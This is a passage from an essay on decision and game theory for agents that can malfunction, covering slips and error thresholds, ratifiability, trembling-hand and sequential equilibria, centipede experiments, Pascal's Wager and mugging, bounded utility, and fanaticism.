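A malfunction might instead swap two acts, so that an agent that decides on a does b with probability e, and one that decides on b does a with the same probability. The difference in expected utility between the two decisions is then (1 − 2e)(U(a) − U(b)). For the robot with the suspect mushroom, eating it had an expected utility of −19.2 and leaving it had −1. If the robot swaps the acts one time in a thousand, deciding to leave the mushroom is worth about −1.02 and deciding to eat it about −19.18, so it should still decide to leave it. It should decide to eat the mushroom only if it does the opposite of what it decides more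 than half the time, because that decision is then more likely to result in leaving it.

The ranking can change at much lower error rates when only one option carries the risk. Suppose that a is better than b if all goes well, that M is worse than both, and that b is perfectly safe. Then b is the better decision when (1 − e)U(a) + eM is less than U(b). Rearranging gives

e > (U(a) − U(b)) / (U(a) − M)

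The numerator is what the agent gains by doing a instead of b, and the denominator is what it loses if a goes wrong. Suppose a robot can take a slightly quicker route past the open control panel of a chemical plant, where a jerk of its arm would cause a disaster. Let U(a) = 100 for the quick route, U(b) = 99 for the slow one, and M = −1,000,000 for the disaster. The threshold is 1/1,000,100, or just under one in a million. If the chance of a jerk is one in a hundred thousand, deciding on the quick route is worth about 90, which is less than 99, so the robot should take the slow one. If the chance is one in a billion, deciding on the quick route is worth about 99.999, so the robot should take it.

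So better engineering can change which decision is rational. The majority vote of three copies described earlier, which makes three errors in a million, is not reliable enough for the quick route, but the vote of five raises that route's value to 99.99. If the robot's only errors were the kind that voting corrects, and the voter itself never failed, the two extra copies would be worth up to 0.99 to the robot on this one trip.

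Usually every option carries some risk. With a separate e and M for each, a is the worse decision when

e_a(U(a) − M_a) − e_b(U(b) − M_b) > U(a) − U(b)

In words, the extra loss expected from errors after deciding on *a* must exceed the advantage of doing *a*. Errors can therefore matter even when they are equally likely after each decision. For example, a robot arm that jerks equally often in a kitchen and in an operating theatre does far more damage in the theatre.

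### Ratifiability

These calculations treat a malfunction as an accident that gives the agent no other evidence about the world. In the theory of ratifiability, the evidence a slip would give matters. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* to deal with Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, a closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may also take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend taking only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. Jeffrey agreed with causal decision theorists that the agent should take both boxes, but he wanted to reach that answer without using the notion of causation.

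His proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, depends on distinguishing an act from the decision to perform it. The agent imagines having made a final decision and uses the credences it would then have to compare all the acts again. The decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still comes out best. Suppose the predictor forecasts final decisions and is right 99% of the time. If you have decided to take one box, you are 99% confident that it holds the million, whichever act you go on to perform. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both $991,000, so the decision is not ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, you are only 1% confident that the million is there. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one $10,000, so this decision is ratifiable.

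Jeffrey's comparison of acts requires some chance that you will not do what you decided, because credences conditional on an act are undefined if you are certain not to perform it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) makes this point about the moment of action, when the chosen act has probability 1. If there is a small chance of a slip, which game theorists call a tremble, the other acts have defined values. Jeffrey's method therefore suits a fallible agent better than one that always does what it decides.

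Skyrms doubts that the method avoids relying on causation. To apply it, the agent has to separate the states that its acts can influence from those they cannot. It could then simply maximise causal expected utility. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability does not always make evidential theory agree with causal theory.

In one of Skyrms's examples, a friendly demon rewards you for doing what he predicted. You get 1 if he predicted the first act and you do it, 2 if he predicted the second and you do that, and nothing otherwise. You are certain that he predicts correctly, and 90% confident that he predicted the first act. On the evidential theory, the acts are worth 1 and 2, so the second is better. On the causal theory, they are worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the first is better. Both acts are ratifiable, so testing for ratifiability doesn't settle the disagreement.

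In other cases no decision is ratifiable. A man knows that Death has an appointment with him at midnight, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death is good at predicting where he will be. Once he decides on either city, he has reason to prefer the other. If Death foresees every decision but no slips, the man survives only if he sets out for one city and ends up in the other by mistake. Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees that no decision is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected utility.

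Bas van Fraassen's objection uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the slips themselves are correlated. Each of two prisoners can inform on the other or stay silent. A prisoner gets 3 for informing alone, 2 if both stay silent, 1 if both inform and 0 for staying silent alone. Informing is better for each whatever the other does, so the causal theory recommends it. The prisoners think alike and know it, so each expects the other to reach the same decision. Van Fraassen adds that each may slip and fail to do what he decides, and that one prisoner's slip is a sign that the other will slip too, though neither causes the other. *Impartiality and causal decision theory* points out that self-knowledge cannot remove this correlation, because the slips do not come from the prisoners' beliefs, desires or deliberation.

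Let q be the chance that the other prisoner slips if you do, and suppose slips are otherwise very rare. If you have both decided to inform, then informing is worth about 1. Staying silent by mistake is worth 2q, since with probability q the other prisoner also stays silent by mistake. If q is above 1/2, this is more than 1, so informing is no longer ratifiable. If you have both decided to stay silent, then silence is worth about 2 and informing by mistake is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q, which is less than 2 when q is above 1/2. Jeffrey's test would then support staying silent, and the evidential theory would again conflict with the causal theory.

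Two robots of the same design that share a power supply could be in this position, since one surge might make both slip. Giving each robot its own supply could bring q below 1/2, and informing would then be the ratifiable decision again, even though neither robot's act ever influenced the other's.

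## What should players believe when a rational opponent makes an irrational move?

An agent that can slip may also face others that can slip. In a game, each player's best move depends on what the others will do. A player therefore needs beliefs about how the others would respond to every move it could make, including moves that no rational player would make. If someone makes such a move, the others have to decide whether it was a slip of the hand or a more serious fault, such as bad reasoning.

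The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. In the short version below, Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. Each cares only about their own money.

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | $2 | $1 |
| Bob stops at the second move | $1 | $4 |
| Ann stops at the third move | $6 | $3 |
| Ann continues at the third move | $5 | $8 |

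Backward induction starts from the last move. Ann would stop there to get $6 instead of $5. Bob would foresee this and stop at the second move to get $4 instead of $3. So Ann stops at once to get $2 instead of $1, and together they get $3 when they could have shared $13.

The argument relies on what Bob would do at the second move. But if Bob gets to move, Ann has already done something that the argument ruled out, and he may wonder whether it is still a good guide to what she will do next. He might doubt that she is rational, as *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out, or doubt that she believes *he* is rational. A little doubt would be enough to change his choice. If r is his credence that Ann will continue again, continuing is worth 3 + 5r dollars to him, which is more than $4 if r is above 1/5. Ann should continue at the first move if her credence that Bob will continue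 is above 1/5.

Rosenthal thought that players should treat such a game as a one-person decision problem and assign a probability to every later move. That leaves open what the probabilities should be. If Bob was initially certain that Ann would stop, he can't conditionalise on her continuing, because he gave that move a probability of zero and would have to divide by it.

### Trembling hands

The usual standard for rational play is Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only his own strategy. A strategy specifies a move for every situation that could arise, including those that never do, so an equilibrium can include irrational moves in situations that never arise. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a shop in a town that already has one. If he stays out, he gets 1 and the owner of the existing shop gets 3. If he opens, the owner can start a price war, which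 leaves both with 0, or give way, which leaves the newcomer with 3 and the owner with 1. "Stay out" and "start a price war if he opens" form a Nash equilibrium, although the owner would do worse by carrying out the threat than by giving way.

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten excluded such threats by requiring equilibrium in every part of the game that forms a game of its own, a requirement he called perfectness. In his 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he admitted that the name had been premature and proposed a stronger test in which every player may tremble.

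As van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains it, a player at each decision point has a small probability ε of suffering "momentary insanity". If s(c) is the probability with which the player means to choose move c, and σ(c) is the probability of c in a moment of insanity, the player actually makes move c with probability

(1 − ε) · s(c) + ε · σ(c)

Selten required σ(c), the probability that a tremble selects move c, to be above zero for every available move, so that play can reach every part of the game. He also assumed that trembles are independent of one another. The players know about the trembles and choose the best intended moves they can. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these games with trembles as ε, the probability of a tremble, shrinks to zero. Selten proved that at least one exists in every finite game whose players remember their own past moves and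 information.

The test matters even in a game with no sequence of moves. Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down while Bob chooses Left or Right. Each gets 1 if they choose Up and Left, and otherwise both get 0. Down and Right form a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 0 by changing alone. Now suppose Bob means to choose Right but has a small probability ε of choosing Left by mistake. Up is then worth ε to Ann and Down is worth 0. Up is better for her however small ε is, as long as it is above zero, so only Up and Left pass the test.

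The robot passing the control panel could ignore errors rarer than about one in a million. There is no such threshold here, because Up and Down tie when nobody errs, and any chance of error breaks the tie. Choosing Down is then a mistake, but Ann loses only ε by it, so the mistake gets smaller as the chance of error does.

In the centipede game, according to Selten, Bob should believe that Ann's hand slipped, which gives him no reason to doubt that she is rational. Her probability of slipping on her next move, ε, is independent of this slip, so continuing is worth only 3 + 5ε to him, and he should stop if ε is below 1/5.

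It is less clear whether players should guard against their own trembles. Suppose Ann gets $1 if someone presses a button. She can leave the job to Bob, who also wants it done, or press the button herself later. If she expects to slip more often than Bob, Selten's theory allows her to leave it to him. In quasi-perfect equilibrium, a variant van Damme proposed in 1984, players allow for everyone's mistakes except their own. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, object that if mistakes are possible, a player has no reason to risk one later when she could secure what she wants now. They seem to be right about an agent that knows it may malfunction.

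### When it matters which mistake was made

Sometimes a player can tell that a mistake has happened but not which one. In a game adapted from van Damme, Ann can stay at home, take the high road or take the low road. Bob learns only whether she has set out, and then goes left or right. If Ann stays at home, both get 2. If she takes the high road, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 when he goes left, and Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0 when he goes right. If she takes the low road, Ann always gets 0, while Bob gets 1 for going left and 4 for going right.

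In one equilibrium, Ann takes the high road and Bob goes left. In another, Ann stays at home because Bob would go right if she left. Going right makes sense for Bob if, given that Ann has left, his credence that she is on the low road is above 1/4. If she takes the low road by mistake with probability ε and the high road by mistake with probability ε², that credence approaches 1 as ε shrinks. If the two probabilities are swapped, it approaches 0. So the ratio of the two probabilities can determine what Bob should believe, even as both approach 0.

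David Kreps and Robert Wilson made such beliefs an explicit part of the solution in 1982. Their sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for every point where a player might have to move. The beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayesian updating would produce as trembles shrink to zero, and every move must be best given the beliefs. Selten requires moves to be best while small trembles are still present, but Kreps and Wilson require this only in the limit. In the two-by-two game, Down and Right therefore form a sequential equilibrium but not a perfect one. Van Damme notes that the two concepts agree for almost all payoffs.

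Both concepts allow Ann to stay at home in equilibrium, because they allow any ratio between the probabilities of her two mistakes. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, rules this out by requiring that a player make a worse move at most ε times as often as a better one. When Bob means to go right, the high road gives Ann 1 less than staying at home, and the low road gives her 2 less. She must therefore take the low road by mistake far less often than the high road. Bob should then go left if she leaves, so Ann should take the high road.

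Myerson's condition suits people who take more care when more is at stake, but not stray particles, which are just as likely to flip a bit when the error would do more harm. In a later theory, John Harsanyi and Selten assumed that all mistakes are equally likely. On that assumption, Bob's credence in the low road is 1/2 and he should go right. The answer may also depend on how Ann makes her choice. If she first decides whether to leave and then picks a road, she would have to slip twice to end up on the low road, because after the first slip she would mean to take the high road. Bob should then go left even if all slips are equally likely.

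Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed quantal response equilibrium in the 1990s for errors that do not vanish. In its most common form, a player chooses act a with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / [exp(λU(a)) + exp(λU(b)) + …]

The sum is over all possible acts, and players calculate the expected utilities U from how the others actually behave, errors included. At λ = 0 everyone chooses at random. As λ grows, errors that lose more expected utility become rare faster than those that lose less.

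In the three-move centipede game, with utility in dollars and λ = 1, Ann continues at her last move 27% of the time. This exceeds Bob's threshold of 1/5, so he continues 59% of the time, and Ann continues at her first move 85% of the time. With λ = 3, these rates fall to 5%, 9% and 16%. A moderate rate of error at the last move can therefore make continuing the better choice at the first, although Bob still learns nothing about Ann from her first move.

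### What people do

In 1992 McKelvey and Palfrey ran the centipede game in a laboratory, with four or six moves. Two piles of money, usually starting at 40 cents and 10 cents, doubled each time a player let the game continue. Of 662 games, only 37 ended at the first move. According to *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), later experiments found the same pattern. In games of about ten moves or more, people overwhelmingly continue at their first opportunity, and the longer the game, the later they stop.

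These people may have cared about their partners' winnings, or doubted that their partners would reason all the way back from the last move. The results don't settle which. But rare, independent slips are a poor explanation of continuing, since most players continue. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* similarly accepts that Selten's account is logically consistent but doubts that it is empirically plausible. A rational player with a human partner should often continue.

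### A slip or a flaw in reasoning?

The economist Ken Binmore had raised a similar doubt about ideal players, first questioning backward induction in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). In a later paper, *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he argues that if backward induction is correct, a player who departs from it has behaved irrationally, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence when planning their replies. On this view, a model of a player has to cover irrational as well as rational behaviour.

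Such evidence can build up quickly. Suppose Bob is playing a hundred-move centipede game with Ann. He thinks that she almost certainly means to stop at every move, and that her hand slips one time in a thousand. He also gives a one-in-a-billion chance that a flaw in her reasoning makes her continue every time. After she has continued three times, three independent slips and one persistent flaw are about equally likely. After she continues a fourth time, the flaw is about a thousand times more likely. The defective chips that repeat the same wrong result would produce this behaviour.

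One surprising move in a short game may not change Bob's mind, but Binmore thinks the analysis should allow for the possibility that it does. The three-move game above has a Nash equilibrium in which Ann stops at once and Bob, if he had to move, would continue with probability 1/5. Ann then expects $2 whether she stops at once or plans to stop at her next turn, so stopping at once is rational but not required. Binmore considers this kind of equilibrium more relevant to the puzzle than the one backward induction selects.

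In 1995, Robert Aumann defended backward induction by proving that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, play follows the backward-induction path. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) states the theorem for finite games without relevant ties, in which each player can see all the earlier moves.

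Binmore accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but objects that Aumann explicitly makes no claim about what players would do if someone left the path. He argues that Ann can't judge whether stopping is rational without a view of what would happen if she continued. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), he allows that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

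Aumann's result depends heavily on the word "knowledge". Asheim (1999) contrasts it with the opposite conclusion from Elchanan Ben-Porath, who found that players who begin certain of one another's rationality need not follow the backward-induction path. Players can lose that certainty when something happens to which they had given probability zero, whereas what a player *knows*, in Aumann's sense, can't turn out to be false. Nobody could have such knowledge about an agent that might malfunction. Aumann's theorem may be true of ideal players in a world without physical error, but it doesn't help Bob after Ann has continued.

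Backward induction requires a weaker assumption than Aumann's. Balkenborg and Winter show, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, that each player needs to know only that the players will be rational at later moves, whatever they did at earlier ones. Bob could reasonably assume this if Ann's first move were due to a brief power surge that had passed, but not if she had a faulty processor. So Selten and Binmore can each be right about different errors, and Bob needs some idea of how often each kind occurs.

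A small doubt about other players' reasoning can matter even if nobody learns anything from past moves. *Backward induction with players who doubt others' faultlessness* (2005) considers players who, when thinking about future moves, assign a small probability to others reaching a different conclusion from the same analysis. In a long centipede game, this doubt is enough to overturn the prediction that the players won't cooperate.

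### A small chance of an irrational opponent

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, informing on the other player counts as defecting and staying silent as cooperating. Subtracting 1 from every payoff doesn't change the players' incentives. Each player then gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If two rational players repeat this game a known number of times, backward induction implies that they will defect in every round.

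In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that Bob has a tiny credence δ that Ann can play only tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Bob's previous move. He gives the rest of his credence to Ann being rational. Using sequential equilibrium, they prove that a rational Ann will imitate a tit-for-tat player until near the end.

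If Ann ever departs from tit-for-tat, she reveals that she is rational. Backward induction then takes over, and both players get 0 in every remaining round. So if Bob has just cooperated, defecting gains her at most 2 in all. Now suppose she cooperates, with n rounds left including this one, and let q be Bob's current credence that she is a tit-for-tat player. At worst she gets −1 this round. Bob can then secure a fair return by cooperating until she defects, and by imitating tit-for-tat she can keep her own total within 3 of his. This guarantees her at least q(n − 2) − 5 from the later rounds. Cooperating is therefore better if

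q(n − 2) − 6 > 2, or n > 8/q + 2

As long as this holds, Ann behaves exactly as a tit-for-tat player would, so Bob learns nothing about her and q stays at δ. If δ is one in a hundred, Ann plays tit-for-tat whenever more than 802 rounds remain. Bob may still defect now and then in some equilibria, but the maximum number of rounds in which anyone defects does not grow with the length of the game. In an equilibrium where neither player could do better in another equilibrium without the other doing worse, nobody defects until about 800 rounds remain. If δ is one in a million, the formula guarantees Ann's cooperation only when more than 8 million rounds remain. The true requirement may be much lower, since Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose.

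Selten's trembles would not have this effect. If Ann sometimes cooperated by accident, independently of what Bob had done, he would have no reason to cooperate in return. Tit-for-tat gives him one because it rewards cooperation in the next round. Kreps and colleagues also tried replacing tit-for-tat with a small chance that a player enjoys mutual cooperation more than defecting alone. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both still defect throughout. If both players' preferences are in doubt, they cooperate until the last few rounds in one equilibrium, but not in others.

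In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and found that it appears to predict behaviour well.

Ann and Bob can also cooperate when Bob knows that Ann is rational but she isn't sure that he knows. Kreps and colleagues show that she will still play tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping to deceive him, and that he will act as if deceived because he profits too. The same happens if she knows that he knows, but he isn't sure that she knows this. Two players can therefore cooperate for most of a long game even though both are rational and both know it, because their rationality is not common knowledge.

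## Can an accident of almost zero probability settle what it is rational to do?

The robot passing the control panel could ignore a one-in-a-billion chance that its arm would jerk, but only because it would lose no more than about a million units of utility in the disaster. If the loss had been ten billion units, the robot should have taken the slow route. If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, any chance of error, however small, could decide the choice when enough is at stake. The oldest example of this kind of reasoning is an argument for believing in God. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept that tiny probabilities can decide choices in this way or to change the theory.

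### Pascal's Wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who thinks God might exist should set about becoming a believer, or "wager for God". If God exists, those who wager for him gain salvation, which has infinite utility. Every other outcome has some finite utility. Let p be your credence that God exists, and f the utility of wagering for God if he does not. Then

EU(wager) = p · ∞ + (1 − p) · f = ∞

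This holds for any p above zero, however small. Not wagering seems to have only finite expected utility, so Pascal concludes that you should wager.

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants the premises of Pascal's argument but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does wagering only if you roll a six, only if your lottery ticket wins, or only if you see a meteor tunnel through a mountain. Later writers often use more ordinary examples. Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, uses a die, while Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use a coin and a lottery with a million tickets.

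Even if you ignore the Wager and go for a beer, with no plan to wager later, there is still some chance that you will end up wagering for God. The same is true of a devil worshipper. Physical error is one source of that chance, since someone who decides against wagering may malfunction and do it anyway. By Pascal's reasoning, every action open to a rational agent therefore has infinite expected utility, so the Wager gives no reason to choose one over another. Antony Duff made the core of this point in 1986.

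Monton replies that if you roll the die and lose, you are back where you started, with the same reason to roll again. You should expect to end up believing after enough rolls, so you may as well believe now. This seems a fair answer to someone who gambles on purpose, but Monton concedes that it does not cover accidents. An atheist who isn't trying to believe may still have some chance of becoming a believer, and the argument gives such a person no reason to try.

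Hájek thinks that decision theory cannot use infinity in this simple way, not that all actions are equally good. One repair replaces ∞ with ω, an infinite number in a system where half of ω is less than ω. The coin-tosser then does worse than the outright wagerer, and the person waiting for the meteor does far worse. Another repair gives salvation a finite utility, large enough to make wagering rational for even the most sceptical person who gives God any chance. Neither repair fits Pascal's view that nothing could be better than salvation, because ω + 1 is more than ω and every finite number has a larger one. That is a problem for his theology, but decision theory does not need this assumption.

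### May an ideal agent rule out its own malfunction?

The argument from accidents works only if every action has a positive chance of ending in a wager. One way to guarantee this is regularity, the principle that a rational agent gives zero credence only to what is impossible. If rationality requires regularity, no ideal agent may be certain that it will not malfunction, because a malfunction is always possible.

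The main argument for regularity is that an agent should be able to learn. If its credence in a hypothesis is zero, conditionalising on new evidence leaves it at zero. A robot certain that its processor had no defects would stay certain even after getting the same sum wrong a thousand times. Abner Shimony gave a second argument in 1970, based on a weaker kind of Dutch book in which the agent cannot win and might lose. For example, a robot with zero credence in its own malfunction would see no harm in a contract that pays it nothing if it works properly and costs it £1,000 if it malfunctions.

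The main argument against regularity comes from continuous quantities. A radium atom could decay at exactly noon, but the probability that it does is zero, as it is for every other instant. We cannot assign every instant a positive probability using ordinary numbers, because fewer than ten instants could have a probability above 1/10, fewer than a hundred could have one above 1/100, and so on, so almost all of them must have probability zero. Some defenders of regularity turn to infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive ordinary number.

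This objection barely helps an agent that wants to rule out its own malfunction. A malfunction at exactly noon may have a probability of zero, but the physics of heat and radiation gives a malfunction at some time in the next hour an ordinary positive probability. Hájek calls his appeal to regularity "overkill", because his argument works if the agent has a positive credence for any reason. An agent that knows it is made of matter has such a reason even if regularity is false.

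On some theories, an agent's evidence includes everything it knows, so an agent that knows it will not malfunction can also give malfunction zero credence. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* raises this possibility for other unlikely events. People do claim to know that they won't drop a cup. But if the robot at the chemical plant could know that its arm would not jerk, it could take the quick route even when the chance of a jerk was one in a hundred thousand, and that would be a bad choice. So either the robot does not know that its arm won't jerk, or it should not rely on that knowledge when so much is at stake.

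### The Pasadena game

With infinite utilities, an accident can make every option equally good. In a game that Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced, every payoff is finite, but an accident can leave the options with no expected utility at all. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The number of tosses determines what the player wins or loses, in units of utility:

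| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ · 2ⁿ/n | (−1)ⁿ⁻¹/n |

The expected utility should be the sum of the last column. Added in the order shown, the terms sum to about 0.69. If you take two gains for every loss (1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 …), they sum to about 1.04, and if you take two losses for every gain, about 0.35. With a suitable order you can get any total, because the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity. Nothing about the game makes one order the right one, so the game has no expected utility.

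Suppose a robot decides to walk away from a machine that offers this game, but there is a chance e that its arm will slip and press the button. If walking away is worth 0, the expected utility of deciding to walk away is (1 − e) · 0 plus e times an undefined quantity. That sum is undefined too, even if e is one in a googol. If every option carries such a chance, none has an expected utility, and the theory can't rank the options, even as equal.

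The problem is easy to repair if the chance of a slip is the same whatever the robot decides. The game cancels when the robot compares its options outcome by outcome, just as a power failure common to all options cancelled earlier. Hájek and Jackson include a rule based on such comparisons in their list of proposed changes to the theory. But if one path passes closer to the machine and carries an extra one-in-a-million chance of a slip, the difference in value between the paths includes a millionth of the game's value, which is still undefined.

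It is doubtful that anyone should give the game a positive credence, since no real machine could pay out prizes that grow without limit. Wilkinson adds that ruling out any possible outcome might be overconfident, but ruling out a particular probability distribution over infinitely many outcomes would be less so. He still thinks the problem is real, because our evidence about the total value of the distant future may support a distribution that also has no expected value. He proposes extending expected value theory to rank such options.

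### Putting a limit on utility

The problem disappears if utilities are bounded, meaning that no outcome is better than some upper limit or worse than some lower one. If the Pasadena payoffs can't go above 100 or below −100, the expected utility is about 0.68 no matter what order you add the terms in. The continuity axiom already excludes infinite utilities, but that is not enough, because it still allows finite utilities to grow without limit, as they do in the Pasadena game.

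Bounds on utility also limit how much a rare accident can affect a choice. Let R be the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. An accident with probability e can change the expected utility of an option by at most eR, so it can reverse the ranking of two options only if they are within 2eR of each other. The paper clip described earlier has a chance of about exp(−2.7 × 10²⁹), or 10 to the power −1.17 × 10²⁹, of tunnelling through its barrier on each try. Even if R is 10¹⁰⁰, multiplying by R adds only 100 to that exponent, so the accident could matter only if the two options had the same expected utility to more than 10²⁹ decimal places. An accident can still break an exact tie, however small its probability, as in the game where any tremble at all made Up better than Down.

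Bounding utility creates its own problems. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on tiny chances of huge rewards, gives the example of an immortal agent that has reached its upper limit. Nothing could make its life any better, so it might stop moving and starve. The essay also raises the problem of how to choose the limit for an agent whose goal is to relieve the suffering of a growing population.

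Bounded utility can cause problems well before an agent reaches the upper bound. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and an agent already has 0.999999. It should then refuse any improvement, however vast, that carries a one-in-500,000 risk of dropping it to 0, because the gamble's expected utility is at most 0.999998. Refusing may be reasonable for someone thinking about their own pleasure, but it seems less reasonable if the improvement is a billion more lives saved.

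### Ignoring tiny chances

Another approach leaves utilities unbounded and ignores very small probabilities. The usual motivation is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, as Hájek and Jackson retell it, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. His credence that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion, so handing over the wallet has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, and he hands it over. Hájek and Jackson point out that the same reasoning applies to any stranger, who also has some tiny chance of being able to provide those days.

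One reply is that the credence should shrink as the promise grows. Robin Hanson suggested this for a mugger who threatens huge numbers of people, since very few people can ever affect so many others. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that, if the chance of affecting X people is about 1/X, humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming would be one in hundreds of billions or less. Hanson's reply also doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers the happy days to Pascal alone.

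Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton think Pascal may keep his wallet, because he can ignore the mugger's tiny chance of delivering. Smith holds that every gamble has some probability threshold above zero, and that a rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than that, because no practical rule can demand infinite precision. Monton argued in 2019 that people who maximise expected utility in cases like these will end up needlessly poor. Pascal's case supports this. Even if he met such a mugger every second for a hundred years, his chance of being paid even once would be about one in three million. The usual assurance that maximising expected value pays off in the long run therefore gives him little reason to hand over his wallet, since he would die long before he could expect to be paid.

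The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose a robot ignores any outcome less likely than one in a billion. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal bit flip, spread evenly over ten million bits. Each flip has a probability of only one in ten billion, so if the robot considered them one by one, it would ignore a serious risk of destruction. It could avoid this by grouping the flips by their effect, but then it needs a rule for how similar two effects must be to count as one outcome.

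Hájek and Jackson report Petra Kosonen's argument that agents who ignore small chances are also open to money pumps, which are series of trades that guarantee a loss. Suppose you ignore chances below one in a million. Ticket A has a three-in-a-million chance of a good prize, and ticket B has half that chance of a prize a thousand times better. You prefer B. But suppose you hold B and will get the ticket only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, your chance of winning with B is 0.75 in a million, which you ignore, while A on the same condition would give you a chance of 1.5 in a million. So you pay a small fee to swap B for A. If the coin lands heads, both chances double, you prefer B again, and you pay another fee to swap back. If it lands tails, you have paid the first fee for nothing. Either way, you would have done better to keep B. You could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second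 swap and refusing the first, but then you would be guided by something other than your ranking of the tickets.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has some unwelcome consequence. In their main example, God visits you on your deathbed and gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers you a different ticket, for ten years with a probability of 0.999. You would lose one chance in a thousand and gain ten times as much life, so you trade. He next offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Ticket n gives you

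10ⁿ years of happy life with probability 0.999ⁿ

Each trade looks as good as the first. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has about a 2 in 10²² chance of working. You have given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

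There are only three ways to respond. You can accept the conclusion, which makes your theory *reckless*. You can reject some trade along the way, which makes your theory *timid* and so lets you pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or you can deny transitivity. Francis, in *Summary*, says it would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win.

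Discounting is timid in an especially awkward way. If you ignore chances below one in a million, you accept the first 13,808 trades and refuse the next because it takes the probability just below your threshold. You treat the next ticket as worthless, even though it offers ten times as many years with almost exactly the same chance. Beckstead and Thomas see no natural place to set such a threshold.

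Bounded utility does better here, because you stop trading when more life would add little utility. If y years have a utility of 1 − exp(−y/100), you make three trades and stop with a 99.7% chance of living a thousand years. You would refuse any further trade that added a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying tonight, even for a trillion years, and many people would find that sensible.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues for the reckless answer when the goods are moral ones. He calls this view fanaticism, on which any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of something good enough. One of his arguments is that rejecting fanaticism makes our choices depend on remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt. With a bounded measure of total value, for instance, the happier the Egyptians were, the closer the world already is to the limit, and the less a further gain is worth. Whether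 to take a gamble today could then depend on how happy they were. He defends this argument against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. It is a serious objection to bounding the value of the whole world, but it has little force against a robot that cares only about its own errands, because the Egyptians' happiness doesn't affect its utilities.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, Schwitzgebel (2024) draws a different lesson from the ticket case. He thinks decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can put it aside without being irrational. That may be enough for a person on their deathbed, but it leaves open what an ideal agent should do instead.

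### Uncertainty about everything else

Christian Tarsney's proposal avoids choosing a threshold. He requires an agent to prefer one option to another only if the first stochastically dominates the second, which means it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some level. By itself, this relation leaves many options unranked, such as a 1% chance of gaining 200 and a sure gain of 1. But an agent who cares about the whole world is also uncertain about much of the value that its choice won't affect. This background uncertainty spreads out the possible totals, and one option may then dominate the other.

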